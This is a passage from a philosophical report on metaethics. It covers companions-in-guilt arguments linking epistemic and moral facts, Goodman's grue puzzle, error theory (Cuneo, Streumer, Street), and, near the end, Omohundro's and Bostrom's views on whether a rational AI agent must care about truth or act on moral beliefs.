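Terence Cuneo and Christos Kyriacou press this point in *Defending the Moral/Epistemic Parity*. According to Heathwood, they distinguish two kinds of probability. One is objective chance, which is clearly descriptive but gives the wrong results. If a coin has tails on both sides, the chance of ten tails in a row is 1, but someone with every reason to think the coin is fair should not expect ten tails. The other depends on what an ideal thinker would believe, or on which evidence a person *ought* to take into account. It may give the right results, but it is normative.

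Heathwood says he means neither. Whether someone's beliefs entail a claim depends on what she believes, but it is an objective matter of logic. He thinks whether her evidence makes a claim likely is objective in the same way. In earlier work, which Cowie cites with approval, Heathwood pointed out that wet streets make it reasonable to think it rained *because* they make rain likely, and not the other way round. That seems right, but one normative fact can explain another. For example, an act may be wrong because it is unfair, and "unfair" is itself a normative term.

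The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented a puzzle that poses a problem for the comparison with entailment. An emerald is "grue" if it is green and first seen before 2030, or blue and not seen before then. Every emerald seen so far is both green and grue. The puzzle is whether we should expect emeralds first seen in 2030 or later to be green, or to be grue and therefore blue.

Almost everyone expects green, but logic and the observations don't favour it. If *E* is the evidence so far, the laws of probability give

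*P*(all green | *E*) / *P*(all grue | *E*) = [*P*(all green) / *P*(all grue)] × [*P*(*E* | all green) / *P*(*E* | all grue)].

Both hypotheses imply that every emerald observed so far would be green, so the last fraction is 1. Someone who started out thinking the two hypotheses equally likely should still think so after seeing a million green emeralds. After seeing this evidence, someone should think green more likely than grue only if they already thought so before.

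The date in the definition of "grue" isn't enough to make the word suspect. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen", which swaps the two colours, could define "green" as "grue if somebody first sees it before 2030, and otherwise bleen". To her, our word would be the one whose definition mentions a date. A better reason to suspect "grue" is that green things resemble one another more than grue things do. That may well be a descriptive fact, but whether it makes the next emerald likelier to be green seems to be an open question. Heathwood removed the open question between "likely" and "reasonable", but a similar one seems to arise between the descriptive facts and "likely".

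Heathwood could say that evidential support is a basic relation, and that it can be non-normative even if nobody can define it in other terms. But error theorists who dislike irreducible facts about reasons may not find this much of an improvement. Cowie grants that the worry has some force, and answers that science can't do without probabilities. Science clearly needs probabilities like the chance that an atom will decay, but the kind that favours green over grue is different. Scientists rely on this second kind whenever they generalise from a sample, which is a good reason to accept that such probabilities exist, but doesn't show that they are non-normative.

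### An exchange about built-in goals

Grue also came up in a debate on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for discussing how to do the most good. In a comment on the post *Morality is Objective*, the philosopher Richard Chappell wrote that justified goals should seem no more mysterious than justified beliefs. Peter Wildeford replied that we have epistemic obligations only because we want accurate beliefs. He added that epistemic standards don't prove there is one true morality, just as the rules of chess don't prove there is one true game.

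Chappell asked whether it is a fact that we should expect green emeralds and not grue ones. Wildeford thought so, but said that this supported his own view. He argued that forming beliefs has a built-in goal, representing reality accurately, and that morality has no such goal. Chappell answered that someone could dispute what beliefs are for, just as people dispute what is worth wanting. He also pointed out that aiming at truth doesn't settle whether to expect green or grue.

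In the same comment, Chappell objected that once someone has fully specified the standard, only "concealed tautologies" remain. It is trivial that the green standard favours green and the grue standard favours grue, but we wanted to know which standard to follow. Wildeford conceded that "reasonable" is relative to a goal even in epistemology. He thought it seems categorical because nearly everyone shares the goal and because the goal is so deeply embedded in the concept of belief. But he denied that the remaining questions are trivial, since it can take a lot of work to find out which view best meets standards such as consistency and explanatory power.

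Wildeford is right that working out what a standard implies can be difficult, as it is in chess or mathematics. He also has a point that belief is tied to truth, as constitutivists stress, while action is not obviously tied to any one goal. But Chappell's example shows that belief's built-in goal of truth explains less than Wildeford needs. If emeralds first seen after 2030 turn out to be blue, the people who expected grue will have achieved the goal of belief, and the rest of us will have missed it. Chappell thinks it was still reasonable to expect green, and surely it was. Wildeford could say that expecting green was the likelier way to reach the truth, but "likelier" here has to mean "likelier given the evidence", and the goal of having true beliefs doesn't determine what the evidence makes likely.

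## From reasons for belief to moral facts

Chappell's suggestion that justified goals are no more mysterious than justified beliefs resembles a popular type of argument for moral facts. Philosophers who use it try to show that an objection to moral facts would also rule out other facts that nobody wants to give up. They call it a companions-in-guilt argument because those other facts would share the supposed guilt of moral facts. For example, someone might conclude that there are no moral facts because people disagree so much about morality. But Cowie (2018) points out in *Companions in Guilt Arguments in Metaethics* that people also disagree about religion, and God either exists or doesn't. So disagreement alone can't show that a subject contains no facts.

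### Cuneo's argument

The best-known version comes from Cuneo (2007), in *The normative web*, and its companions are epistemic facts, which concern what people have reason to believe. Fletcher (2009), in *Uneasy Companions*, sets out the core of the argument:

1. If there are no moral facts, there are no epistemic facts.
2. There are epistemic facts.
3. So there are moral facts.
4. If there are moral facts, moral realism is true.
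5. So moral realism is true.

Step 1 is the parity premise and step 2 is the existence premise. Step 4 may not seem to follow, since there could be moral facts that depend on people's attitudes. But Cuneo uses "moral realism" more broadly than this report does. For him it means that moral claims purport to state facts, and that some of them are true because there are irreducible moral facts. Fletcher notes that this definition doesn't require the facts to be independent of minds. If realism does require independence, step 4 needs a separate argument.

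Cuneo's opponents include error theorists such as Mackie, who argue in two stages. They first claim that moral judgements imply, as part of their meaning, that people have categorical reasons to act. For example, someone who judges a stranger wrong for being cruel for fun assumes that the stranger has a reason to stop, even if he is enjoying himself and his society permits it. They then argue that no such reasons exist.

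Richard Garner, quoted in Wittwer's *Moral Error Theory, Explanatory Dispensability and the Limits of Guilt*, finds it "hard to make sense of a demand without a demander". Other error theorists object that categorical reasons would be irreducible, meaning they wouldn't consist in any non-normative facts. *Moral Error Theory without Epistemic Error Theory* (Rowland 2020) contrasts such reasons with reducible ones. A reason to go for a beer after work may just be the fact that a beer would satisfy a desire, and a reason of etiquette may just be a fact about local customs. But the reason to pull a drowning child out of a pond seems to remain even if the bystander doesn't want to get wet and nobody in his society would expect him to help.

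Reasons for belief seem to be the same in both respects. In Wittwer's example, life expectancy statistics show that you will almost certainly die before your 120th birthday. You should believe this even if you desperately want it to be false. Nobody has to demand that you believe it, and the reason to believe it doesn't seem to consist in your desires or in local customs. If the error theorists' objections rule out the reason to save the child, they appear to rule out this reason too.

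Even if an argument of this kind works, it doesn't show where error theorists went wrong. A stubborn error theorist can also accept the parity premise and give up epistemic facts along with moral ones.

### Whether the two kinds of fact are alike

Cuneo finds four similarities between moral and epistemic facts. Both kinds involve categorical reasons, divide into corresponding types, and apply to much the same things, such as people and their attitudes. Some moral facts are also hard to separate from epistemic ones, as when a jury wrongs a witness by disbelieving her because of her accent.

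Cuneo then considers six common complaints about moral facts: they depend on non-moral facts in a way that is hard to explain, they are supposed to motivate people by themselves, they supply categorical reasons, it is unclear how anyone learns about them, they don't seem to explain anything, and people disagree about them. He argues that anyone who accepts epistemic facts faces the same difficulties.

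Some of these objections carry over better than others. Fletcher thinks Cuneo could have dropped the one about motivation, since moral facts themselves don't motivate people; at most, moral judgements do. He also doubts that disagreement affects morality and epistemology equally. Cultures differ about what counts as evidence, but he finds it hard to imagine a coherent set of epistemic norms as unlike ours as some moral codes are. A person who expects emeralds to be grue would have such norms, but no society seems to have reasoned that way.

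The complaint about categorical reasons matters most. Instrumentalists deny that it applies to epistemic facts, because they think evidence gives someone a reason only if following it serves her ends. Cuneo replies that what people have reason to believe would then vary with their goals. He also argues that instrumental reasons are just as mysterious as categorical ones, presumably because we still need to explain why anyone ought to take the means to her ends. Jean Hampton and Christine Korsgaard make a similar point. Hallvard Lillehammer answers that one can accept that people ought to take the means to their ends without thinking that reason determines what those ends should be. For example, a traveller who wants to reach Larissa is irrational if he takes a road he knows leads elsewhere, but he could lack any wish to go there without being irrational.

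Reductionists such as Heathwood accept that epistemic reasons are categorical, but think they are nothing more than facts about probability. Critics ask why reasons for belief should be reducible if reasons for action are not. Cowie suggests three explanations in *Good News for Moral Error Theorists*.

One proposed difference between reasons for belief and reasons for action is about motivation. Many error theorists think that nothing can be a reason for someone unless it could move her. On a view that goes back to Hume, people act only when they have a relevant desire, so a reason independent of all their desires couldn't move them to act. But someone who looks out of the window can come to believe that it is raining without wanting anything. So there could be categorical reasons for belief but not for action.

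Another explanation is that a belief succeeds as a belief when it is true, while a desire succeeds as a desire when it is satisfied. The nature of belief might therefore explain why there are epistemic reasons. But a cruel desire can be satisfied as fully as a kind one, so the nature of desire doesn't explain why there would be moral reasons.

Cowie also suggests that well-informed people might agree about what evidence requires but still disagree about morality. If so, moral words may not refer to any single thing.

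All three explanations rely on disputed claims. Many moral realists already reject the view about motivation. Cowie admits that the point about aims needs a lot more work, and Enoch's shmagent helps to show why, since belief could have an aim without anyone having a reason to fulfil it.

Jonas Olson, an error theorist, tries to reject parity. In *Moral and Epistemic Error Theory* (2018), he argues that error theorists can plausibly deny that epistemic reasons are irreducible even if moral reasons are. According to Wittwer, Olson had earlier allowed that some reasons for belief are hypothetical and others depend on a practice. A historian, for example, might have reasons that come from the standards of historical research, much as a chess player has reasons from the rules of chess. Error theorists do not object to either kind.

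Ramon Das objects that error theorists don't treat morality so leniently. Stephen Finlay has proposed that moral reasons, too, are always relative to some end or standard. Olson and Richard Joyce reject this as an account of moral judgements, and Das argues that their objections apply equally to epistemic judgements. When we tell a paranoid man that he has no reason to think the postal service is spying on him, we don't seem to mean "if you want the truth" or "by the standards of inquiry". This is a good point about how people talk, but Willoughby's example of telling people to eat vegetables suggests that we often leave out a condition that still applies.

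Rowland defends the parity premise against most of its critics but offers error theorists another way to escape it. They could base their theory on what Stephen Darwall calls second-personal reasons, which a person has because somebody else has the authority to demand something of her. In Darwall's example, Alice is standing on Beth's foot. Alice has a reason to move because she is causing pain, and another because Beth is entitled to demand that she move. If an act can be wrong only when there are second-personal reasons, and nobody has the authority such reasons require, then nothing is wrong. We would still have reason to believe that dinosaurs existed, because that reason doesn't depend on anyone's authority to demand that we believe it.

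This clearly distinguishes the two subjects, but the resulting error theory is rather mild. It allows that Alice has a categorical reason to move because she is causing pain, and that people have categorical reasons to give money to prevent malaria. Someone who finds demands without demanders mysterious is unlikely to be satisfied with a theory that accepts these reasons.

### Cowie's charge that the argument undermines itself

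Cowie argued in 2014 that the two premises are in tension. People usually support the existence premise by saying that denying all epistemic reasons is self-defeating, but denying all moral reasons is not. Epistemic reasons therefore have support that moral reasons lack, and an error theorist could accept them as a special case. If epistemic reasons have no special support, appealing to them adds nothing to the case for moral reasons. Cowie compared this to the way some philosophers believe in numbers because science can't do without them, but don't conclude that every other abstract object exists too.

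Wittwer reports that both Das and Rowland think Cowie requires too much parity between moral and epistemic reasons. The two must share the feature that error theorists object to, but we needn't have the same grounds for believing in both. Suppose a zoologist dismisses a report of a new animal because it describes a mammal that lays eggs. Once he has seen a platypus lay an egg, he needs a different objection, even if he has much better evidence for the platypus than for the new animal.

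Cosker-Rowland, who also proposed the escape through second-personal reasons, argues in reply that moral and epistemic reasons are instances of one relation and differ only in what they are reasons for (*Rescuing Companions in Guilt Arguments*, 2015). If "reason" were ambiguous the way "bank" is, we couldn't use it once to cover both. But we can say that a child's struggling in the water is a reason both to believe that she will drown and to jump in after her.

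This evidence from language is fairly weak, because a word can have one meaning and still apply to things with very different authority. A nurse's spelling and the dose she gives can both be correct, but it doesn't follow that she has the same sort of reason to get both right.

But if there is only one relation, someone who already believes in epistemic reasons can accept moral reasons without believing in a new kind of thing, only in more things of a kind she already accepts. Cosker-Rowland thinks this is a small drawback, and far less serious than having to say that people are mistaken whenever they think they have a moral reason to do something.

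Cosker-Rowland also imagines coming home from a South Pacific island to find that a very young daughter knows how many people live there, when they got the internet, and what they like to eat. Suppose we somehow know that nothing explains her correct answers. After enough of them, it would be unreasonable to dismiss her next answer about the island just because her knowledge would be inexplicable, though we should still distrust fortune-tellers. Similarly, once we know that some categorical reasons exist, their strangeness alone is no longer enough reason to doubt that there are others of the same kind.

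Cosker-Rowland concludes only that we shouldn't doubt moral reasons merely because they would be categorical, which is weaker than Cuneo's conclusion that moral facts exist. The girl's correct answers give us some reason to trust her next one, but it is less clear that the existence of epistemic reasons gives us any reason to believe in moral ones. The zoologist who has seen a platypus still needs evidence of the other animal.

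In his later paper, Cowie presents the problem as the dilemma described earlier: epistemic reasons are either reducible, and so unlike moral reasons, or something an error theorist can deny. He calls this a "master argument" because it combines the existing worries about companions-in-guilt arguments into one. Das doubts that any such argument could show that the companions strategy is incoherent. He thinks the main question is whether epistemic reasons are categorical in the strong sense that error theorists have in mind.

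Das seems right about the logic. If epistemic reasons are both categorical and irreducible, the two premises can be true together, whatever error theorists are willing to grant. But Cowie's dilemma makes it hard to see how the argument could persuade an error theorist, and as he notes in his survey, much of the argument's appeal was that it seemed able to.

### Facts that explain nothing

Some arguments for moral error theory don't mention categorical reasons at all. Wittwer sets out one that Joyce and Olson have developed:

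1. The best explanation of why people have the moral beliefs they do doesn't involve moral facts.
2. If so, we should believe that there are no moral facts.
3. So we should believe that there are no moral facts.

Their explanation is evolutionary. Our ancestors left more descendants if they thought they had special duties to their families, whether or not they had any. By contrast, beliefs about nearby predators helped them because those beliefs were true. Step 2 applies Ockham's razor, the principle that we should not believe in things that explain nothing. Most people stopped believing in witches for a similar reason.

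Cuneo thinks this argument, too, would rule out epistemic facts. Creatures that learned from experience survived because the future resembled the past. Saying that they also grasped a fact about reasons for belief adds nothing to this explanation.

Wittwer replies that nobody can coherently use the argument against epistemic facts. Ockham's razor is a principle about what we *should* believe, so anyone who relies on it accepts at least one epistemic fact. If she then uses it to conclude that she should believe there are no epistemic facts, she is thinking "There are epistemic facts, but I should believe that there aren't any", which Wittwer considers irrational. The argument against moral facts creates no such conflict, so he concludes that explaining nothing is a problem for moral facts but not for epistemic ones.

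One could try to avoid the conflict by weakening the principle, so that we merely have no obligation to believe in things that explain nothing. Wittwer answers that this is too weak, since we should deny that there are witches, not just stop asserting that there are. He adds that such a weak principle wouldn't threaten moral facts.

His defence of moral error theory requires the error theorist to accept genuine epistemic facts, so she can't object that moral facts are mysterious simply because they supply categorical reasons. Olson can't use this defence, because he thinks that all reasons for belief are hypothetical or depend on a practice.

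Companions theorists can also use Wittwer's point to support their own view. If following a principle would mean rejecting the very facts it relies on, the principle must need an exception. The natural exception is for facts we can't do without when we decide what to believe. But David Enoch argues that we can't do without normative facts when we decide what to *do*, and it seems arbitrary to make an exception for one kind of deliberation and not the other. This may not be enough to defend moral facts in particular, since a woman choosing between two jobs needs reasons, but not necessarily moral ones.

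### Denying every reason for belief

An error theorist who finds none of these differences convincing can still reject the existence premise. Cuneo calls this view epistemic nihilism. If there is any reason to believe it, the view is false. If there isn't, Cuneo thinks three things follow. Nobody would make a rational mistake by rejecting nihilism, which makes it "polemically toothless". No belief would be better justified than any other. And there could be no arguments for anything, because the premises of an argument are supposed to support its conclusion.

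Fletcher objects that Cuneo equates evidence for a claim with a reason to believe it. A nihilist can say that her premises are evidence for nihilism and deny that anyone has a reason to believe it. For instance, a proof that there is no largest prime number would be sound even if nobody had a reason to believe its conclusion. Cuneo acknowledges this worry in a footnote and says how he would reformulate his argument.

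Olson's answer is similar. An argument for the error theory can be sound without giving anyone a categorical reason to accept it. Readers who want to know the truth about morality have a hypothetical reason to accept it, and they are probably the only readers he needs to persuade. Cuneo can still object that someone who doesn't care about the truth makes no mistake by ignoring the argument. But Olson already thinks that nobody violates a categorical reason, so this is not a new problem for him.

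Rowland argues that nihilism leads to global scepticism, because a person who knows something must be justified in believing it, and nihilists deny that any belief is justified. Cowie replies on the nihilist's behalf that "justified" might mean only that the person has good evidence. We could then know many things without having categorical reasons to believe any of them.

All these replies require evidence to be non-normative. If "likely given the evidence" already means something like "reasonable to expect", as the puzzle about green and grue emeralds suggests it might, then nihilists who deny that there are reasons for belief must also deny that there is evidence, and say that a million green emeralds are no evidence that the next one will be green.

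Campbell doubts that anyone can, even in her own case, accept that there is evidence for a claim but deny that there is a reason to believe it. Suppose Abe finds a tiger's paw print in the forest and says, "I have evidence that there is a tiger nearby, but no reason to believe it." Campbell thinks this is absurd in much the same way as Moore's sentence about the rain. It does sound absurd, but that may be partly because anyone near a tiger has a strong practical reason to know about it. The passer-by at the Hume memorial sounds less absurd if she says that she has evidence the number of visitors is even but no reason to form any belief about it. Still, if she does consider whether the number is even, it would be odd for her to treat the register as irrelevant.

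Nihilists face a different problem about the nature of belief. Some constitutivists think that nothing counts as a belief unless a norm of truth applies to it. If they are right and there are no normative facts, then nobody believes anything, not even nihilism. Cowie's survey lists three possible replies. Nihilists can deny that belief involves a norm, but must then explain transparency differently. They can try to reduce the norm to something non-normative. Or they can accept that there are no beliefs, which leaves them with a lot to explain about thought and action. The problem doesn't arise if Shah and Velleman are right that someone who applies the norm is accepting a standard, not reporting a fact.

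### A theory that nobody can believe

Bart Streumer thinks that all normative judgements are mistaken, including judgements about reasons for belief. Laskowski (2018) says in *Reductivism, Nonreductivism and Incredulity About Streumer's Error Theory* that Streumer reaches this view by eliminating the alternatives.

Part of the case comes from Frank Jackson. Two acts can't differ morally unless they also differ in some other way. So for any moral word, Jackson argued, there could be an immensely long description, with no moral words in it, that necessarily applies to exactly the same acts. If descriptions that necessarily apply to the same things pick out the same property, there are no irreducibly moral properties, and Jackson concluded that moral properties are descriptive. Streumer thinks that normative properties can't be descriptive either, so he concludes that there aren't any. Laskowski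 thinks that believers in reducible properties and believers in irreducible ones both have good replies.

Streumer's response to the charge of self-defeat is unusual. In *Can we believe the error theory?* (2013), he argues that nobody can believe his theory. His reasoning, which Forcehimes and Talisse (2016) discuss, goes roughly like this:

1. Nobody can have a belief while believing that there is no reason at all to have it.
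2. Nobody can fail to believe what she believes to follow from one of her own beliefs.
3. Anyone who understands the error theory well enough to believe it knows that, if it is true, there is no reason to believe it.
4. So anyone who believed the theory would also believe that there was no reason to believe it, which step 1 rules out.

Streumer thinks this helps his case. A theory can be true even if nobody can believe it, and if nobody can believe this one, we should expect it to seem incredible. In a review of Streumer's book *Unbelievable Errors*, Koons (2018) agrees that its main thesis cannot be believed but thinks philosophers can still value a paradox.

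Step 1 seems too strong. The passenger whom Shah and Velleman describe concludes that her plane won't crash and still believes it will. She might well admit that she has no reason to believe this. Some critics therefore suggest that Streumer is entitled only to the weaker claim that nobody can *rationally* hold a belief they think they have no reason to hold. If so, a person could believe the error theory irrationally, and Streumer couldn't explain its incredibility by saying it is impossible to believe.

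In *On Believing the Error Theory*, Hyun and Sampson (2014) also raise several objections to Streumer's argument. Forcehimes and Talisse think his argument survives its earlier critics, but they add their own criticism. In *No, We Cannot* (2016), Streumer replies to another critic and maintains that the error theory is unbelievable. In *Self-Defeating Beliefs and Misleading Reasons*, Chevarie-Cossette (2018) agrees with Streumer that we have no reason to believe that there are no reasons, but denies that this has anything to do with what we are able to believe.

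Even if Streumer is right about what people can believe, the existence premise remains plausible. Most people are much surer that wet streets give Sally a reason to think it rained than of any principle about when two descriptions pick out the same property. Streumer can reply that they are surer only because they can't help believing that she has this reason. But people also can't help believing that they have hands, and that is no reason to doubt that they do.

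### Street on reasons that depend on attitudes

Someone can accept that there are epistemic reasons and still reject realism about them. Sharon Street does this in *Evolution and the Normativity of Epistemic Reasons* (2009). She grants that if every tiger so far has been carnivorous, this is a reason to believe that the next one will be. But she thinks that whether this is a reason ultimately depends on the "attitudes of the agent whose normative reasons are in question" (quoted in Campbell).

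Street had argued earlier that evolution shaped our values regardless of whether they matched independent moral truths. Critics replied with a companions-in-guilt argument that similar reasoning would count against independent truths about reasons for belief, a conclusion they thought absurd. Street responded by accepting that reasons for belief depend on attitudes too.

Evers (2015), in *Street on evolution and the normativity of epistemic reasons*, summarises her argument as a dilemma. The realist either accepts or rejects a certain account of belief, roughly that treating some considerations as reasons is part of what it is to believe anything. According to Street, a realist who accepts this account can't consistently say that reasons for belief are independent of attitudes, because the attitudes involved in believing already explain why evidence gives believers reasons. A realist who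 rejects it has no scientifically credible explanation of why our ways of forming beliefs match the independent truths about reasons. Evers argues that neither option is very threatening to realists.

The realist does seem able to explain why we respond to epistemic reasons. Natural selection favoured creatures whose expectations about tigers were usually true. If epistemic reasons are considerations that make beliefs likely to be true, it is not surprising that we respond to them. But morality has no obvious equivalent. Natural selection favoured parents who cared for their children because their genes spread, whether or not caring for children is good. This explanation may therefore defend realism about epistemic reasons while weakening the analogy with moral ones.

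On Street's view, the passer-by at the memorial can have a reason to believe what the register shows even if she has no interest in the number. The reason comes from attitudes she has simply because she forms beliefs. But if moral reasons are like this, they will depend on what each person values. *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality* describes Street as holding that whether something is a reason for an agent to act depends on that agent's own normative point of view. A man who valued cruelty consistently enough might then have no reason to stop being cruel. (The same paper argues that her view of epistemic reasons is inconsistent with her claim that her theory of practical reasons is true from every point of view.)

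So if "moral facts" included facts of this kind, Cuneo's first three steps could be correct and moral realism, in the sense used here, could still be false. Wittwer points out that error theorists and robust realists would both refuse to call these moral facts, because they think moral judgements are about something independent of attitudes. But if they say the same about epistemic judgements, then Cuneo needs to show that there are attitude-independent reasons for belief, and Sally's confidence that it rained is not enough to do so.

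### The four views and Cuneo's premises

The four views on the value of truth lead to different responses to Cuneo's argument. In the following table, the parity premise is the claim that if moral facts involve categorical, irreducible reasons, epistemic facts do too. The existence premise is the claim that there are facts about what it is correct or reasonable to believe.

| View | Parity premise | Existence premise | From moral facts to realism |
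|---|---|---|---|
| True belief is good for its own sake | Can accept it | Accepts it | Leaves this open |
| True belief is good only as a means | Rejects it, because epistemic reasons depend on ends | Accepts it, with hypothetical reasons | Leaves this open |
| Aiming at truth is part of belief | Rejects it if action has no similar aim | Accepts it, unless the norm of belief states no facts | Rejects it if the facts depend on attitudes, as Street thinks |
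| Truth is a standard with no authority | Rejects it, because the standard gives no authoritative reasons | Accepts it for correctness only | Leaves this open |

None of these views requires anyone to be a nihilist. Most of the disagreement is about parity, as Das's diagnosis would suggest. (Cowie includes the word "categorical" in the existence premise. If we state it his way, instrumentalists reject that premise instead, as do those who think that truth is only a standard.)

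Someone who thinks true belief is good for its own sake is still far from moral realism. If Williams is right, truthfulness can be intrinsically valuable because people need to treat it that way and can make sense of doing so, which doesn't require values that are independent of them. Even if the value of truth is independent of everyone's attitudes, it is only one value, and someone could consistently agree with Ross that knowledge is good in itself while denying that cruelty is wrong.

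A moral realist doesn't have to worry either if truth turns out to be valuable only as a means. She loses an example of a categorical reason, but she may have other grounds for believing in moral facts, as Heathwood does. An instrumentalist might even need moral facts. If the woman with the lawn treatment ought to find out whether it harms her neighbours, even though she doesn't care about them, a moral reason explains why she should believe what the evidence shows.

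## What a rational agent must value

Even if the woman with the lawn treatment has a moral reason to find out whether it harms her neighbours, she might recognise that reason and still not care. A moral realist may hope that a fully rational person couldn't be so indifferent, because good reasoning would lead her to the moral truth and knowing it would motivate her. In that case, caring about truth would lead her to other values.

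The hopeful argument goes roughly like this:

1. A rational agent responds to reasons for belief.
2. So it cares about truth, whatever else it wants.
3. If there are moral truths, an agent that cares about truth and reasons well will come to believe them.
4. An agent that believes a moral truth will act on it.
5. So if there are moral truths, a rational agent that reasons well enough will act on them.

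Hardly anyone rejects step 1. Instrumentalists reject step 2 unless "cares about truth" means only that the agent has a use for it. Those who think truth is a standard without authority also reject step 2, since an agent can meet a standard without caring about it. Error theorists can accept every step, because they think there are no moral truths for the agent to find. Some realists doubt step 3, since moral truths might exist without anyone being able to discover them. Step 4 is the most disputed, and realists can reject it as easily as error theorists can.

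### Truth as a means to almost any end

An agent can respond well to evidence while wanting truth only for its uses. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argues that sufficiently advanced artificial systems of any design will tend to model their own workings and improve themselves, unless something counteracts the tendency. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a lecture on the same subject, he describes a robot that wants only to play chess. A better algorithm would help it in every later game, but a careless change might alter its goals, so it has a strong reason to understand itself before it changes anything.

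Omohundro also expects such systems to update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. He appeals to a theorem from economics that others can exploit any agent that doesn't behave as if it maximised expected utility and updated in this way. That is, they can make it lose resources without getting anything it values in return. Circular preferences are the simplest weakness of this kind. Someone who would rather be in Memphis than New York, in New York than Chicago, and in Chicago than Memphis could drive between them for ever without ending up anywhere better by her own standards.

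In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) agrees that agents with a wide range of goals will want better reasoning and many kinds of information. But he thinks the threat of exploitation gives them only a limited reason to be consistent. An agent whose credences break the laws of probability could lose money to a clever bookmaker, but the risk is small if it never bets. Knowledge also takes time to acquire and space to store, and an agent with reliable advisers may need little of its own. Bostrom's example from nature is the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its brain.

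His main claim about goals, the orthogonality thesis, is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal (what this report calls a terminal value). He allows some exceptions, such as an agent with an urgent desire to be stupid, which might not stay intelligent for long. But he sees no obstacle to a superintelligent machine whose only final goal is to calculate the decimals of pi, or to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, a goal much like that of Sosa's man on the beach.

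The sand counter would want to know a lot of physics and engineering, but only to improve its counts. Bostrom includes scientific curiosity among the values we can't assume a superintelligent agent would have. If he is right, step 2 is true only in the weak sense that nearly every agent has a use for some truths.

That sense is too weak for step 3. If people will try to stop the sand counter from doing what they think is cruel, it needs to know what they think is cruel. Whether they are right matters to it only if moral facts affect what happens. A realist who thinks that moral facts explain nothing must therefore admit that the sand counter has no reason to look for them. Other realists think that moral facts such as injustice cause revolts, so an agent that wanted to predict revolts would need to know what was unjust. But it would want to know this only because the knowledge was useful,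 just as it might want to know about the weather.

### Curiosity, usefulness and duty

People who care about truth often have other motives for seeking it. In *Why Truth?*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and artificial intelligence, distinguishes curiosity, usefulness and duty. Each motive leads people to investigate different questions. A curious person pursues whatever intrigues her most, even if an easier question would matter more. Someone who wants truth for its uses asks how much an answer is likely to improve her choices. Someone who sees truth as a duty must decide which truths are important, and will probably criticise others who prefer not to look.

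Yudkowsky sees drawbacks in curiosity and duty as motives for seeking truth. Curious people may stop checking an answer once the mystery has gone, and stories about gods and heroes used to satisfy curiosity as well as science does. Seeking truth because it is useful corrects this, because an aeroplane built on false beliefs may fall out of the sky. He is suspicious of duty because people can mistake an arbitrary set of manners for good reasoning and, when they get something wrong, protest that they behaved properly. Even so, he thinks people need some explicit rules to reason better than their ancestors did. He regards all three motives as important and calls curiosity the most foundational.

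A curious person values truth for its own sake. But Yudkowsky is describing why people like him care about truth, and his account doesn't imply that an agent without curiosity is making a mistake. Elsewhere he denies that any argument would persuade every possible mind. This is plausible if minds are physical systems, because for any argument, someone could in principle build a mind that took it in and carried on as before.

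A moral realist can accept this. One could also build a mind that expected emeralds to be grue and that no argument about evidence would change, and most of us would say it was reasoning badly. So if some minds would ignore an argument for being kind, that doesn't show that the argument is flawed. It does show that an agent can understand a moral argument without acting on it. The realist has to say that such an agent is irrational, and explain why.

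### Whether moral belief moves people

Michael Smith's "moral problem", which the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2012) describes, shows what step 4 requires. It consists of three claims that are each plausible but seem inconsistent together:

- Moral judgements express beliefs about moral facts.
- Moral judgements motivate the people who make them.
- Beliefs can't motivate anyone without a separate desire.

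The hopeful argument relies on the first two claims, so its defenders usually reject the third, which goes back to Hume. They think believing an act is cruel and wrong can by itself motivate someone to avoid it.

Expressivists, who liken moral judgements to desires, reject the first claim instead and can easily explain the second. But if they are right, an agent could have true beliefs about every matter of fact and never make a moral judgement, because no amount of evidence would force it to have the relevant desire.

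Others reject the second claim, which philosophers call motivational internalism. (Internalism about reasons is a different view, about what can be a reason for someone.) According to Bromwich (2013), opponents of motivational internalism cite psychopaths and people with depression, who seem to make sincere moral judgements without being moved by them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* describes a more extreme figure, the amoralist, who is apparently rational and strong-willed, makes moral judgements, and is completely indifferent to them.

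An internalist can reply that the amoralist doesn't herself judge that anything is wrong, and only reports what other people call wrong. This protects step 4 but makes step 3 harder to defend. The amoralist may know exactly how much an act will hurt somebody, whether the victim consented, and what every moral theory implies about it. If she still has no moral belief until she cares, it is unclear how evidence and good reasoning could be enough to give her one.

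A more cautious internalist says only that moral judgements motivate rational people. Christine Korsgaard made room for this view in a 1986 paper, which Velleman (1996) discusses in *The Possibility of Practical Reason*. A consideration may fail to move someone because it isn't a reason for him, or because he isn't responding rationally to a reason he has. The amoralist's indifference therefore shows neither that she has no moral reasons nor that she is irrational. Velleman points out that someone who builds concern for morality into the definition of a rational agent has to justify doing so, and Korsgaard accepts that such requirements need an ultimate justification.

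Bostrom avoids this dispute by making his claim about intelligence, which for him means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. He borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures except those that will occur on a Tuesday. The man would rather suffer agony next Tuesday than a slight pain on any other day. Parfit thought this preference irrational, but the man could still be very good at planning how to satisfy it.

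Even if some moral facts necessarily motivate anyone who fully understands them, Bostrom thinks an agent could plan superbly but lack the ability to understand them fully. A realist might find this gap odd, because we seem to use many of the same abilities to think about morality as about anything else. But Bostrom also points out that an agent may have other desires strong enough to override its moral beliefs. If so, step 4, the claim that the agent will *act* on its moral beliefs, would be false even if those beliefs always gave it some motivation. The hopeful argument could be right about agents that are rational in a demanding sense, but we could still infer little from it about what a clever agent would do.

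### Facts about what it is rational to do

Defenders of the hopeful argument can reply that their opponents also rely on claims about what agents ought to do. Ben Garfinkel (2019) makes a similar point in *Realism and Rationality* about the "rationalist community", a loose group of people, many influenced by Yudkowsky, who discuss how to reason and choose well. Garfinkel thinks many of them deny that there are facts about what people should do or think, yet also seem to claim that people ought to update their credences by Bayes' rule and do whatever they expect will best satisfy their preferences.

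Some of them reject the idea that anything tells us what we should do, and even seem to conclude from this that we should just do what we want. Garfinkel objects that this makes no more sense than concluding that we should all open souvenir shops. If there are no facts about what we should do, it isn't a fact that we should do what we want.

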